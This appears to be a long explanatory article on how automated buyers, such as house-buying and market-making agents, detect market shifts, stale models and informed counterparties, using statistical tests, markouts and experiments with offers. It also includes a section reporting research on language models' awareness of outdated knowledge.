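In a label shift, the mix of outcomes changes, but houses with a given outcome look the same as before. Suppose a drought raises the share of houses with failing foundations from 2% to 6%. If 60% of faulty houses and 10% of sound ones have cracked walls, the chance that a cracked house is faulty rises from 11% to 28%. The share of houses with cracks rises only from 11% to 13%, but a model trained before the drought will underestimate the risk that a cracked house is faulty.

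A concept shift changes the link between features and price. If mortgage rates rise, for example, every house might sell for $10,000 less than an identical one did in the spring.

An agent that compares the houses now for sale with earlier ones will notice the flats and might notice the extra cracks. It can miss the fall in prices completely, because a lower price doesn't change a house's size or age, and comparing more houses doesn't help. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) makes the general point that an agent without outcomes can detect only shifts that alter the inputs.

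### Comparing old and new samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose 40% of the houses in last spring's data are smaller than 1,500 square feet, compared with 55% of this month's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates this gap at every possible size and uses the largest gap. If that is 15 percentage points, two samples from the same source would differ by at least that much about 20% of the time with 100 houses in each sample, but only about 2% of the time with 200.

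An agent that tests 20 features has 20 chances of a false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by 20. The agent would then need about 300 houses in each sample to count the same gap as a change.

A kernel test compares all the features at once. It measures whether houses in the same sample resemble one another more than they resemble houses in the other sample. To find out how large a difference chance can produce, it pools the two samples, splits them at random hundreds of times and repeats the measurement on each split.

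*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared such tests on two collections of small images altered in various ways, such as by adding noise or rotating them. The best method ran the images through an existing classifier and compared the classifier's outputs, much as a house buyer might compare this month's valuations with last spring's. The table gives the share of shifts this method detected.

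| New images examined | All shifts | Shifts affecting 10% of images | Shifts affecting every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 26% |
| 100 | 47% | 25% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 54% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 79% | 66% | 86% |

A shift that affects one case in ten therefore escapes a sample of 1,000 almost half the time.

Some shifts that the tests detect are harmless. In one collection of handwritten digits, they flagged a difference between the standard training and test images, apparently because the sixes in one part slant slightly more. To find out whether a shift matters, Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting the true outcomes for the most unusual new cases and checking the model against them. A house buyer could send appraisers to the 30 houses that least resemble its old data.

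Tests that include outcomes can also detect concept shift, a change in the link between features and outcome. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) used five families of artificial data in which only this link changed. Tests that looked at one feature at a time missed the change in four families and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data was generated. Tests that examined features and outcomes together detected it every time.

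A test that includes outcomes can still miss a change if it examines each column separately. One such test failed in two of the five families. In housing, such a test would miss a year in which large houses lost value and small ones gained it while the overall spread of prices stayed the same.

Pullu and colleagues also added artificial shifts to 137.5 million rows of data from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. For strong shifts, the best test flagged about 80% of the affected stretches of data, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. It couldn't reliably detect shifts that changed fewer than about 0.6% of outcomes. Another test flagged shifts everywhere because some columns behaved like ID numbers, which always differ between old and new records. Listing numbers and sale dates could cause the same false alarms for a house buyer.

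### The cumulative-sum rule

A test designed for a single use gives too many false alarms if the agent repeats it every day. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 100 independent daily checks have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one. Sequential tests allow for repeated checking. One of the oldest is the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up disappointing results and raises an alarm when the total is too large to blame on bad luck.

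After each resale, the agent does the following:

1. It subtracts the actual profit from the expected profit and divides by the standard deviation of its results. This is the shortfall.
2. It subtracts an allowance, here 0.25, so that the total tends to drift down when nothing is wrong.
3. It adds the answer to a running total, and resets the total to zero if it has become negative.
4. It signals a change when the total reaches a threshold, here 8.

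In symbols,

new total = max(0, old total + shortfall − 0.25).

The buyer with the $20,000 discount expects to break even on average. If its results have a standard deviation of $10,000, five resales might go as follows.

| Profit on resale | Shortfall | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | −0.4 | 0 |
| −$9,000 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| −$12,000 | 1.2 | 1.60 |
| $3,000 | −0.3 | 1.05 |
| −$15,000 | 1.5 | 2.30 |

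After the unseen $10,000 fall in the market, this buyer loses an average of $5,000 a deal, so the average shortfall is 0.5 and the total rises by about 0.25 per resale. At that pace the total would reach 8 after 32 resales. The actual average is about 29, because the total can't go below zero, so early good luck does little to delay the alarm. If the market hasn't changed, the rule gives a false alarm about every 740 resales. These figures assume that results follow a bell curve and don't influence one another.

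An allowance of 0.25 suits this case because it is half the drop the agent is meant to detect. A larger allowance would detect big drops faster but could leave small ones undetected for a long time.

### Tests that stay valid however often the agent looks

The 740 is an average, so a false alarm can come much sooner. The chance of a false alarm in any 100 resales is about one in eight, and if the rule runs long enough, a false alarm is certain. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a guarantee about the average even permits a rule whose false alarms come mostly at the start.

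Newer tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They measure evidence as winnings from an imaginary bet that something has changed. Suppose half of all resales normally do worse than expected. The agent starts with $1 and multiplies its balance by 1.4 after each worse result and by 0.6 after each better one. The multipliers average 1, so the bet is fair as long as nothing has changed, and the chance that the balance ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. The agent can check the balance after every resale and raise the alarm at $20. For a false-alarm chance of at most 1%, it waits until the balance reaches $100.

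Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses e-values to monitor whether a deployed model's stated probabilities remain accurate.

After the $10,000 fall, about 69% of results would be worse than expected, and the balance would reach $20 after roughly 40 resales if the betting began when prices fell. But the balance usually shrinks before the fall, because a 40% gain doesn't make up for a 40% loss. After 100 resales before the fall, it would typically be about a sixtieth of a cent, and the agent would then need about 155 more resales to detect the fall.

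*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) greatly reduces this problem by dividing the initial dollar among many bettors who start at different times. The one who starts just after the change hasn't lost anything yet. In one simulation, an earlier method typically took 24 observations to detect a change that came immediately and 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 observations. Across the simulations, the new method was two to four times as fast when the change came that late. In a test with 8,000 normal photographs followed by corrupted ones, the new method needed 51 photographs to detect the change and the earlier method needed 245.

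Liu and colleagues prove that any test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must become more cautious over time, so some slowing in detection is unavoidable. Their experiments monitored scores calculated from inputs and would have missed a pure concept shift, but an agent could apply the same kind of betting test to its resale results.

Both methods are conformal martingales. A martingale is, in mathematics, the balance of a fair bet, and "conformal" means the bet is on ranks. In one common version, the agent ranks its error on each new house among its errors on earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to take any rank, so the agent doesn't have to assume errors follow a bell curve.

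*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two of these monitors side by side to identify the kind of shift. One tracks only features, and the other also tracks outcomes. If only the monitor with outcomes raises an alarm, the link between features and outcomes has probably changed. If both do, the new cases probably differ too much from the old ones for the model to handle. If only the features have shifted, the system gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones and keeps running.

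On three datasets, this system detected concept shifts after an average of 116 to 190 outcomes, compared with 537 to 803 for an earlier method. Prinster and colleagues cut the delay to between 102 and 156 outcomes by guaranteeing only the average time between false alarms. In these experiments, however, each outcome arrived as soon as the model had made its prediction.

### Waiting for houses to resell

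Suppose an agent buys 15 houses a day, takes 90 days to resell each one, and judges its offers only by houses it bought after the market fell. It will have bought about 1,350 houses before the first of these is resold. At an average loss of $5,000 per house, it will lose about $6.75 million on them. The cumulative-sum rule then needs 29 resales, which takes two days. If the agent was buying 15 houses a day before the fall, the loss would be larger, because if the acceptance rate rose from 33% to 50%, the agent would buy about 2,000 houses in those 90 days.

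Since nearly all the delay comes from waiting for resales, the agent can afford a higher threshold.

| Threshold | Resales needed to detect the fall | Resales between false alarms | Time between false alarms at 15 resales a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 140 | 9 days |
| 8 | 29 | 740 | 7 weeks |
| 12 | 45 | 5,700 | 1 year |

Raising the threshold from 8 to 12 delays the signal by about a day, and false alarms become almost eight times rarer.

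The agent can detect a market-wide fall much sooner if it also tracks resales of the houses it owned before the fall. Those houses now sell for $10,000 less than it expected, twice the drop in the calculation above, so the rule would signal after about 11 resales at the new prices. This works only when the change affects the houses in stock. If market prices don't change but better informed sellers discover the agent, its old stock will sell as expected while every new purchase loses money. The agent then has to wait the full 90 days for resale evidence, although its acceptance rate may give an earlier clue.

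The agent can also learn from other people's sales before it resells its own houses, or pay for independent appraisals of a random sample of the houses it values. *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) describes a way to detect a change in a model's quality when the true outcome is known for only a few cases. Appraisers can be out of date too, so a fresh appraisal is weaker evidence than a sale.

Separate monitors for each neighbourhood can find local changes that a city-wide average would hide, but they are slow. If the agent spreads 15 resales a day evenly over 50 neighbourhoods, each neighbourhood gets one about every three days, and collecting 29 takes more than three months, on top of the 90-day wait. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) sets out rules for limiting false alarms across many such monitors, but these rules don't increase the number of sales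 in each neighbourhood.

### Results that come only from accepted offers

When an owner refuses an offer, the agent can't resell the house and learn what it was worth. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that can be observed only if an earlier decision went a certain way. They also occur in lending, where, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan.

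Retraining on these results can mislead an agent even when the market hasn't moved. The buyer with the $20,000 discount ends up with houses worth, on average, $20,000 less than it estimated. If it refits its model on those houses, the model will be right about them, and its estimates for similar houses will drop by $20,000. If the buyer then deducts the usual discount, it will have allowed for adverse selection twice. It will offer $40,000 less than its original estimate, and nobody will accept.

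When the market moves, results from completed purchases understate the change. House prices fell by $10,000 in the example, but the average result dropped by only $5,000 because the agent's offers had become more generous and attracted owners of better houses. If the agent lowers its estimates by the $5,000 it observed, it will still lose $2,500 a deal. Each further correction halves the loss but takes another 90 days if the agent learns only from new purchases.

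An agent that undervalues a whole neighbourhood may never detect the error, because owners there refuse its offers and it gets no results that would reveal it. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example of this problem in which a deployed model receives outcomes for only one kind of case. Retraining the model on those outcomes can't show whether it was right to reject the others.

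A house-buying agent can avoid this problem more easily than a lender can. Many owners who refuse its offer sell to someone else, and in many places the price becomes public, so the agent can compare it with its original estimate. Some bias remains, because other owners keep their houses and the agent never sees a price for them. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), this kind of bias is harder to correct when whoever makes the selection knows more than the records show, as house sellers often do.

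### When the agent moves the prices it learns from

An agent's own offers can also change the market. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases where acting on a prediction changes the outcome being predicted. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a recommended driving route that becomes congested because so many people follow it.

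A large house buyer pushes prices up by adding to demand, and its purchases also enter the sales records that it uses to refit its model. Suppose an agent adds $10,000 to its estimates to win more houses and makes half of all purchases of one type of house, while other buyers pay the true value. The average recorded price is then $5,000 too high, and so are the agent's estimates after it refits. The agent adds $10,000 again to these new estimates, which raises the next average further. The estimates settle $10,000 above the true value, and the offers $20,000 above it.

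At that point the estimates match the recorded prices on average, so comparing the two shows no error. Researchers call this performative stability. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes it as a fixed point where predictions match the outcomes of acting on them. The agent in this example would still lose $20,000 on every house it resold at its true value.

The size of the effect depends heavily on market share. If the agent made only 6% of sales, as iBuyers did in Phoenix in 2018, its estimates would settle only about $640 too high. *Performative Prediction* (2023), an introduction to the field, likewise treats a company's power over the people whose behaviour it predicts as fundamental. The agent can break the loop by leaving its own purchases out of the data, but it can't remove its influence on what other buyers pay.

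Sellers may also change their behaviour once they learn which features raise the model's valuation. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* mentions borrowers who alter their finances to improve their credit scores. If a house-buying model adds $15,000 for a renovated kitchen, some owners will fit new cupboard doors and report a renovation. Houses with "renovated" kitchens will then be worth less than the model predicts, so the agent will have caused a concept shift. Refitting the model would lower the premium, but sellers would then have a reason to look for another feature to exaggerate.

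### Whether language models notice that they are out of date

Language models tend to place the present near the end of their training data, as van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). When the researchers put a different year in the prompt, the models gave that year as the current one in 94.6% of tests, but their choice between past and future tense in sentences about particular years matched the new date in only 1.7%. The tested models were open and mostly small, so the strongest commercial models may behave differently.

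Models' own reports of where their knowledge ends are also unreliable. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions about 2,226 American facts tied to specific dates, including monthly mortgage rates and share prices. On the questions that a model couldn't answer just by repeating last month's figure or picking the most common outcome, OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 76% of the time, although it claimed to know only 38% of all the facts. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. Its answers were no better than guesses for dates after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know the facts for dates up to early 2023. Its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. Llama's mistake is more dangerous for an agent that sets prices, because GPT-5's leads at most to an unnecessary search.

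A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a fact has changed since the model was trained. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six open models about facts such as who coaches a team or owns a company. The usual measures of confidence and consistency were almost useless for picking out the facts that had changed, scoring between 0.49 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier using the models' internal activity scored between 0.80 and 0.93.

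In a simulation where an agent could check only 20% of its answers, this classifier found 63% of the outdated ones. A simpler method, which prioritizes the kinds of facts that tend to change most often, found 49%. The simpler method may be more practical because it doesn't need access to a model's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually can't see.

Agents with search tools must also decide when to look something up again. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models conversations that resumed after a gap and compared their decisions with people's. Even when every message carried a timestamp, no model scored above 65% for agreement, where 50% is chance. A general reminder that time had passed made almost no difference. Detailed examples of when to check again helped some of the more advanced reasoning models, and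 additional training greatly helped the smaller models.

Looking something up doesn't help if the source is old. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) gave models real documents containing advice that had since been withdrawn. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading a single outdated document. In a separate test with other models, dates alone did little to change whether they followed old advice. When the researchers also stated when the advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and the largest Llama model in at least 47.

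None of these studies measured how much money an agent lost by trading on old information, and GPT-5.5 is the newest model they tested. Their results still suggest that an agent should record an expiry date for each price, along with the date it found the price. Medical guidance often has an official withdrawal date, but prices rarely do, so the agent's developer would have to set the expiry date based on how fast each price moves. A gold price might expire after a minute and an estimate of a house's value after a few weeks.

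## Testing whether counterparties are selecting against the agent

An agent can detect that something has changed without knowing whether the market has moved or better-informed counterparties have started trading with it. For an automated house buyer, the first clue is usually how often owners accept its offers.

### The acceptance rate

In the earlier example, the share of owners who accept an offer $20,000 below the estimate rises from 33% to 50% after an unseen $10,000 fall in prices. The agent can watch for this with a version of the cumulative-sum rule. It adds 3 to the running total for each acceptance, subtracts 2 for each refusal, and raises an alarm at 60. Before the fall, the average change per offer is

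⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓,

so the total tends to stay near zero. After the fall, it is

½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +½.

At that pace the total would reach 60 after 120 offers. On average the alarm comes sooner, after about 110 offers, because the total can't go below zero, though 60 or 170 offers wouldn't be unusual. At 30 offers a day, that takes about four days. If nothing has changed, a false alarm comes about once in 29,500 offers, or every 2.7 years. These figures assume that owners decide independently and reply at once. If they have five days to reply, the alarm may come up to five days later.

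By the time the alarm goes off, the agent has bought about 55 houses and lost about $275,000 on them. If it had waited for resale results, it would have bought about 1,350 and lost $6.75 million.

A higher acceptance rate can also be good news, because a rival may have closed or an advertisement may have reached owners who are keener to move. Suppose a quick sale becomes worth $20,000 to owners instead of $10,000, because the school year is about to start. Half of them will accept, the same share as after the fall in prices. Their houses are worth $15,000 less than the estimate on average, but the agent pays $20,000 less than the estimate, so it gains $5,000 a deal. Zillow's executives also credited strong demand, so an agent needs more evidence before it accepts that explanation.

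The acceptance rate can even fall while selection gets worse. Suppose the agent offers $5,000 below its estimate, and some owners are well informed while the rest know no more about their houses than the agent does. All of the less informed owners accept, but only 58% of the well-informed ones do. If the share of well-informed owners grows from 40% to 60%, the acceptance rate drops from 83% to 75%, and the agent goes from an average profit of $1,250 per offer to an average loss of $625. An agent that watches only for a rise in the acceptance rate would miss this, so it should keep a second running total for falls.

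Extra trading is a clearer signal in the market-making model of Adadurov and colleagues than in home sales, because homeowners are less predictable than the model's ordinary traders. Those traders trade the same amount whatever the quote, so extra trading can come only from informed traders who have found more out-of-date quotes.

### Markouts

A markout is the gain or loss on a trade when the agent revalues it at the market price a fixed time later. If the agent buys at a price *p*, and the market price is *M*(*τ*) after a time *τ*, the markout is

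*M*(*τ*) − *p*.

For a sale it is *p* − *M*(*τ*). The later price has to come from outside the agent's model, because a stale model would give the purchase the same high value as on the day of the deal.

Averaging markouts by counterparty and by time shows which counterparties are costing the agent money and how. In this invented example, a dealer that believes a share is worth $100 buys shares from four customers at $99.95 each. The figures are average markouts in cents.

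| Customer | After 1 second | After 1 minute | After 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| B | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| C | +4 | −3 | −15 |
| D | −6 | +1 | +5 |

Customer A sells for reasons unrelated to the price, and the dealer keeps its 5 cents. Customer B sells when the quote is already out of date, so the dealer's whole loss appears immediately. Customer C seems to know something that the market learns over the next hour. Customer D sells enough to push the price down, but the price then recovers. A dealer that looked only at the first second would reject customer D and accept customer C.

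Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, measured how markouts change as a simulated market fills with more troublesome traders. They had a simple program always offer to buy ten lots and sell ten at the best available prices, then revalued its trades after 30 seconds. In a calm market, the program should make about half a tick per lot (a tick is the smallest possible price change).

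| Other traders in the market | Average markout, in ticks |
|---|---|
| Random traders only | 0.45 |
| Plus traders who react to the current balance of orders | 0.26 |
| Plus traders who follow that balance over time | −0.06 |

The last group causes sustained price moves, so the program often bought just before a fall or sold just before a rise. Individual trades varied a lot around the average. In the third market, the standard deviation was 1.27 ticks, so an average over 100 independent trades would typically be off by about 0.13 ticks.

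Offering prices one tick worse for customers raised the average markout in the third market to 0.59. Those prices aren't necessarily more profitable, because fewer customers trade at them. An agent that maximised its average markout would hardly trade.

Cheridito and Weiss left their main program, which learns and adapts its orders, out of this comparison because its markouts would have reflected changes in its own behaviour as well as changes in the market. Any agent that keeps adjusting its prices has this problem. Such an agent could make a small share of its offers by a fixed rule, so that changes in those offers' markouts reflect the market or the counterparties.

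#### Measuring the loss at the moment of the trade

Adadurov and colleagues object that markouts can fail to reveal informed trading. They measured markouts in the Ethereum pools they studied from the Binance market price at the moment of the trade, not from the price the trader paid. After five seconds, the market had moved in the trader's favour in only 34% to 40% of trades in every pool, or about half of the trades after which the price moved at all.

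Those figures would look similarly harmless no matter how many traders were informed. An arbitrageur trades because Binance's price has already moved and the pool's hasn't, and Binance's next move is about as likely to be up as down.

The loss shows up if the agent also looks at the price it traded at. The markout on a purchase has two parts:

*M*(*τ*) − *p* = [*M*(0) − *p*] + [*M*(*τ*) − *M*(0)].

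A trade's result has two parts, the gain or loss at the moment of the trade and what the market did next. Adadurov and colleagues recommend measuring the immediate gain or loss with the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the trade price and the market price. The advantage of traders who followed a price trend, described earlier, showed up in the effective spread, but their five-second markouts were almost the same as those of traders who went against the trend.

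Neither part is enough alone. The first detects customer B but misses customer C, whose information hasn't reached the market yet. The first part is also harder for a house buyer, which can't look up a house's market price on the day of the deal but can get a rough figure by paying for an independent valuation.

### Estimating the share of informed traders

A dealer that doesn't know who its customers are can try to estimate how many are informed from the overall pattern of buying and selling. The best-known estimate is PIN, the probability of informed trading, which Easley, Kiefer and colleagues introduced in 1996. Their model assumes that ordinary traders place a steady number of buy and sell orders each day, and that informed traders join in on one side when they receive private news. If news arrives on a share *α* of days and brings *μ* extra trades, and ordinary traders make *b* purchases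 and *s* sales a day, then

PIN = *αμ* ÷ (*αμ* + *b* + *s*).

If news arrives on 30% of days and brings 200 extra trades on each of them, and every day also has 400 ordinary purchases and 400 ordinary sales, then an average of 60 out of 860 daily trades are informed. The probability of informed trading (PIN) is therefore 7%.

The model's weak point is its assumption that the number of ordinary trades is steady. In *A comparison of some structural models of private information arrival*, Duarte, Hu and Young (2018) fitted the model to the oil company Exxon Mobil's shares in 2012. The model predicted between 61,779 and 62,759 trades on 95% of days without private news, but the actual range for 95% of all days was 34,960 to 103,778. Because the model can explain a busy day only by private news, it classified nearly every day with above-average trading as a day when someone had private information.

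For the median stock, a crude rule that flags every day with above-average trading explains about 59% of the variation in the model's daily probability of private news. But people also trade more when they disagree about a company, rebalance their portfolios or want to reduce their tax bills. Duarte and colleagues tested two alternative models, and the amount of trading explained only 4% to 10% of the variation in those models' daily probabilities. The alternative that also uses price changes did somewhat better in checks against company insiders' trades and later price reversals.

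#### The dispute over VPIN

A faster measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume. As *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) sets it out, VPIN is the average over recent blocks of

|volume from buyers − volume from sellers| ÷ total volume,

counting each trade by the side that started it. If buyers started 700 of a block's 1,000 trades and sellers 300, and all the trades were the same size, the block scores 0.4. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed the measure in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, where they present it as a useful indicator of the volatility that informed trading causes.

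In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2013) argue that VPIN adds nothing to simpler measures. Market data often don't record who started a trade, so Easley and colleagues infer this from price changes. VPIN then rises whenever the price has just moved a lot, and volatile periods tend to continue, so it predicts volatility even if no trader is informed. Once Andersen and Bondarenko controlled for current volume and volatility, VPIN had no predictive power.

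Andersen and Bondarenko also dispute VPIN's most famous success. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and VPIN's inventors, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, said that it had reached a record level beforehand. Andersen and Bondarenko found that one version of VPIN had been higher on 26 earlier days than at the start of the crash, and another version on 49. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), the inventors reply that their critics attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research supports them. Andersen and Bondarenko answer that the supporting studies confirm VPIN's correlation with later volatility but don't compare VPIN with current volatility. The critics have the better argument here, since an agent can measure current volatility much more easily than VPIN.

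*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) records whether the buyer or the seller started each of 1.2 billion trades on Polymarket, where people bet on real events. The standard methods for inferring a trade's direction were right about half the time. Using the recorded directions to calculate VPIN, the study found that forecasts were less accurate in markets with higher VPIN, even after allowing for the number of trades. It calls this result indicative because it could calculate VPIN in only three of eight categories of market.

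VPIN can't help an iBuyer, because every one of its deals is a purchase from an owner and the imbalance is always 100%.

### When everyone can see who is trading

Some markets now publish which account placed each order. On Hyperliquid, an exchange for contracts that track cryptocurrency prices, every order carries the address of a wallet, a pseudonymous account. *Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) used these records to test whether the same accounts stay expensive to trade with.

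Zhai scored 2,314 wallets that had each placed at least 100 suitable orders in the first ten days of July 2026. The score measures how far the price moved in a wallet's favour in the ten seconds after its orders, so a high score is bad for whoever traded with that wallet. The table shows, in basis points, how some of the groups did over the following ten days.

| Wallets, ranked on the first ten days | First ten days | Next ten days | Share of trading in the next ten days |
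|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | −1.13 | 0.27 | 0.4% |
| Fifth tenth | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.3% |
| Ninth tenth | 0.96 | 1.09 | 11.0% |
| Highest tenth | 2.56 | 2.20 | 25.1% |

The wallets that had been most expensive to trade with stayed expensive. Those that had looked most profitable did not stay that way, so their low scores were probably mostly luck. A dealer could reasonably charge the highest-scoring tenth more, but it would be a mistake to offer the lowest-scoring tenth a better price. Refusing to trade with the highest-scoring tenth would mean giving up a quarter of the trading.

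When Hyperliquid's price differed from an outside reference price, the highest tenth of wallets traded towards the outside price only 41.3% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the lowest tenth. This suggests that the highest tenth's advantage didn't come simply from copying other exchanges' prices faster. The advantage was also still visible after five minutes, so it wasn't just a brief price move caused by their own orders.

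Tracking the highest tenth of wallets also improved forecasts. A model that used only anonymous prices, quotes and trades explained 10.88% of the variation in one-second price changes, and adding these wallets' activity raised that to 12.31%. Zhai repeated the test with 200 comparison groups of equally active wallets, and the largest gain from any of them was smaller by a factor of 1.6. The paper doesn't show whether a market maker could profit from this after fees and delays.

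One trader can use several wallets. More than half of the trading in the second period came from wallets without enough history to score, and a trader with a bad record can presumably open a new wallet. The scores also go out of date, although updating them daily gave similar results.

Most homeowners sell too rarely to build a record, but a house buyer can still compare groups of sellers, such as estate agents selling their own homes, professional investors and ordinary families.

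### Varying offers and paying for inspections

The signals so far come from trades the agent would have made anyway. The agent can get better evidence by varying its offers at random. For example, it could offer some owners $10,000 below its estimate and others $30,000 below, regardless of what it knows about each house.

In the worked example, the houses the agent buys at the smaller discount are worth $15,000 less than the estimate on average, and those it buys at the larger discount are worth $25,000 less. The $10,000 difference arises because lower offers deter the owners of better houses. If owners knew nothing that the agent didn't, the two groups of houses would have the same average value. A $10,000 fall in the market would lower both averages by $5,000 and leave the difference unchanged, so this experiment measures selection even when prices are changing.

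To buy 30 houses at each price, the agent would need to make about 60 offers at the smaller discount and 180 at the larger one. It would lose $150,000 on the first group and gain $150,000 on the second, so it would break even. Making all 240 offers at the larger discount would have gained it $200,000, so the experiment costs $200,000. Smaller variations in price cost less per offer but need more purchases to produce a clear answer. Random offers also produce results in neighbourhoods where the agent's usual offers are too low for anyone to accept.

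A cheaper method is to compare the houses whose owners accepted with those whose owners refused. The reasoning is the same as in the insurers' correlation test. If owners are using private knowledge, then among houses the agent valued equally, those whose owners accepted should turn out to be worth less. Where sale prices are public, the comparison costs almost nothing, but it takes months and leaves out owners who decide not to sell at all.

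Independent inspections are quicker. The agent should pick the houses at random and arrange the visits before the owners answer, because an owner who has refused an offer has little reason to let an inspector in. Suppose an inspection with a valuation costs $1,000, and valuation errors have a standard deviation of $10,000. If half of owners accept, 60 inspections would cover about 30 houses whose owners accept and 30 whose owners refuse, for $60,000. If the agent in the example buys 15 houses a day, it loses $75,000 a day after the market falls.

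Inspections also help explain a loss. If the inspector finds damp or cracked foundations missing from the agent's records, the owners probably knew about them. If the houses are in good order but valuations based on current sales show they are worth less than the agent estimated, its prices are more likely to be out of date.

### Telling selection from a market move

An agent that looks only at its purchases can easily mistake a falling market for better informed sellers, because both make the houses it buys worth less than it expected. The refused houses help separate the two. The table uses the earlier example of the buyer with the $20,000 discount and compares the average value of houses with the buyer's estimates. In the third row, hidden differences between houses have grown, so a house can be worth up to $45,000 more or less than the estimate, instead of up to $30,000.

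| What has changed | Share accepting | Accepted houses | Refused houses | All houses | Profit per deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | −$20,000 | +$10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Market $10,000 lower | 50% | −$25,000 | +$5,000 | −$10,000 | −$5,000 |
| Larger hidden differences | 39% | −$27,500 | +$17,500 | $0 | −$7,500 |
| Both | 50% | −$32,500 | +$12,500 | −$10,000 | −$12,500 |
| Owners keener to sell quickly | 50% | −$15,000 | +$15,000 | $0 | +$5,000 |

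The average across all houses shows whether the market has moved. To calculate it, the agent must weight the accepted and refused houses by their actual shares of its offers. The gap between accepted and refused houses measures selection. It is $30,000 in the first row, stays the same when the market falls or owners become keener to sell, and widens to $45,000 when owners have more hidden information to act on. The buyer already breaks even with a gap of $30,000, so a gap is a reason to change its offers only if it is wider than that.

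With 60 inspections of the kind described above, the estimated average across all houses would usually be within about $4,000 of the true figure, and the estimated gap within about $9,000. That is accurate enough to detect the changes in the table, but not changes half as large. The gap stays steady in the example only because hidden values are spread evenly and every owner knows them. In a real market, it would vary somewhat with the offer price.

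A market maker can compare its counterparties with one another. Zhai also scored each wallet after subtracting the average markout of other wallets trading the same currency in the same minute. This removes price moves that affected everyone, and the main results held up. But if nearly all of a dealer's customers are exploiting the same out-of-date quote, subtracting their average makes each of them look harmless.

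Some events change both the market and what sellers know. A drought that cracks foundations lowers the average value of houses and gives some owners a new fault they can keep from buyers. The figures would then resemble the fourth row, and the inspectors' notes would show how much of the fall came from cracked foundations and how much from lower prices for sound houses.

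## Deciding whether and how much to commit

An agent has to commit money before it knows how its recent deals have turned out. It must decide what price to offer, how many deals to have open at once, and when to make no offer.

### The rule before paying

An agent that wants to avoid losing money should offer no more than

expected value, given that this counterparty accepts this price, minus costs.

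The agent has to recalculate the expected value for every price it considers, because the price affects who accepts. It should start from an estimate already shrunk towards the average and allow for the ways its model could be wrong. To do that, it lists the possibilities, such as an unnoticed fall in the market, and averages the value across them, weighting each by its probability times the chance that the counterparty would accept in that case.

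In the house example, the owner's private information *u* ranges from −$30,000 to +$30,000, and a quick sale is worth $10,000 to the owner. Now suppose the whole market may be $10,000 higher or lower than the model assumes, with equal probability, and owners know which. In thousands of dollars, let *d* be the discount and *x* the error in the market level. An owner accepts if *u* is at most 10 − *d* − *x*, so

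share accepting = (40 − *d* − *x*)/60,

profit per deal = (*d* + *x* − 20)/2.

The agent multiplies these together and averages the results for *x* = 10 and *x* = −10. For any discount up to $30,000, this gives

expected profit per offer = −(30 − *d*)²/120.

Every discount below $30,000 therefore loses money on average, so unseen market moves raise the break-even discount in the earlier example from $20,000 to $30,000. The average share of owners who accept falls from 33% to 17%.

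The agent has to set its price for the worse case, a fallen market, because a deeper discount drives away the profitable deals first. At a discount of $20,000, it buys three houses in a fallen market for every one in a risen market. At $25,000, it buys five for every one. At $30,000, no seller accepts in a risen market, so all the agent's purchases come from a fallen one.

Smaller errors matter much less. If the market may be *e* thousand dollars too high or too low, the break-even discount is 30 − √(100 − *e*²) when *e* is at most 10, and 20 + *e* when *e* is above 10.

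| Possible error, either way | Break-even discount | Average share accepting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | 33% |
| $5,000 | $21,340 | 31% |
| $8,000 | $24,000 | 27% |
| $10,000 | $30,000 | 17% |
| $15,000 | $35,000 | 17% |

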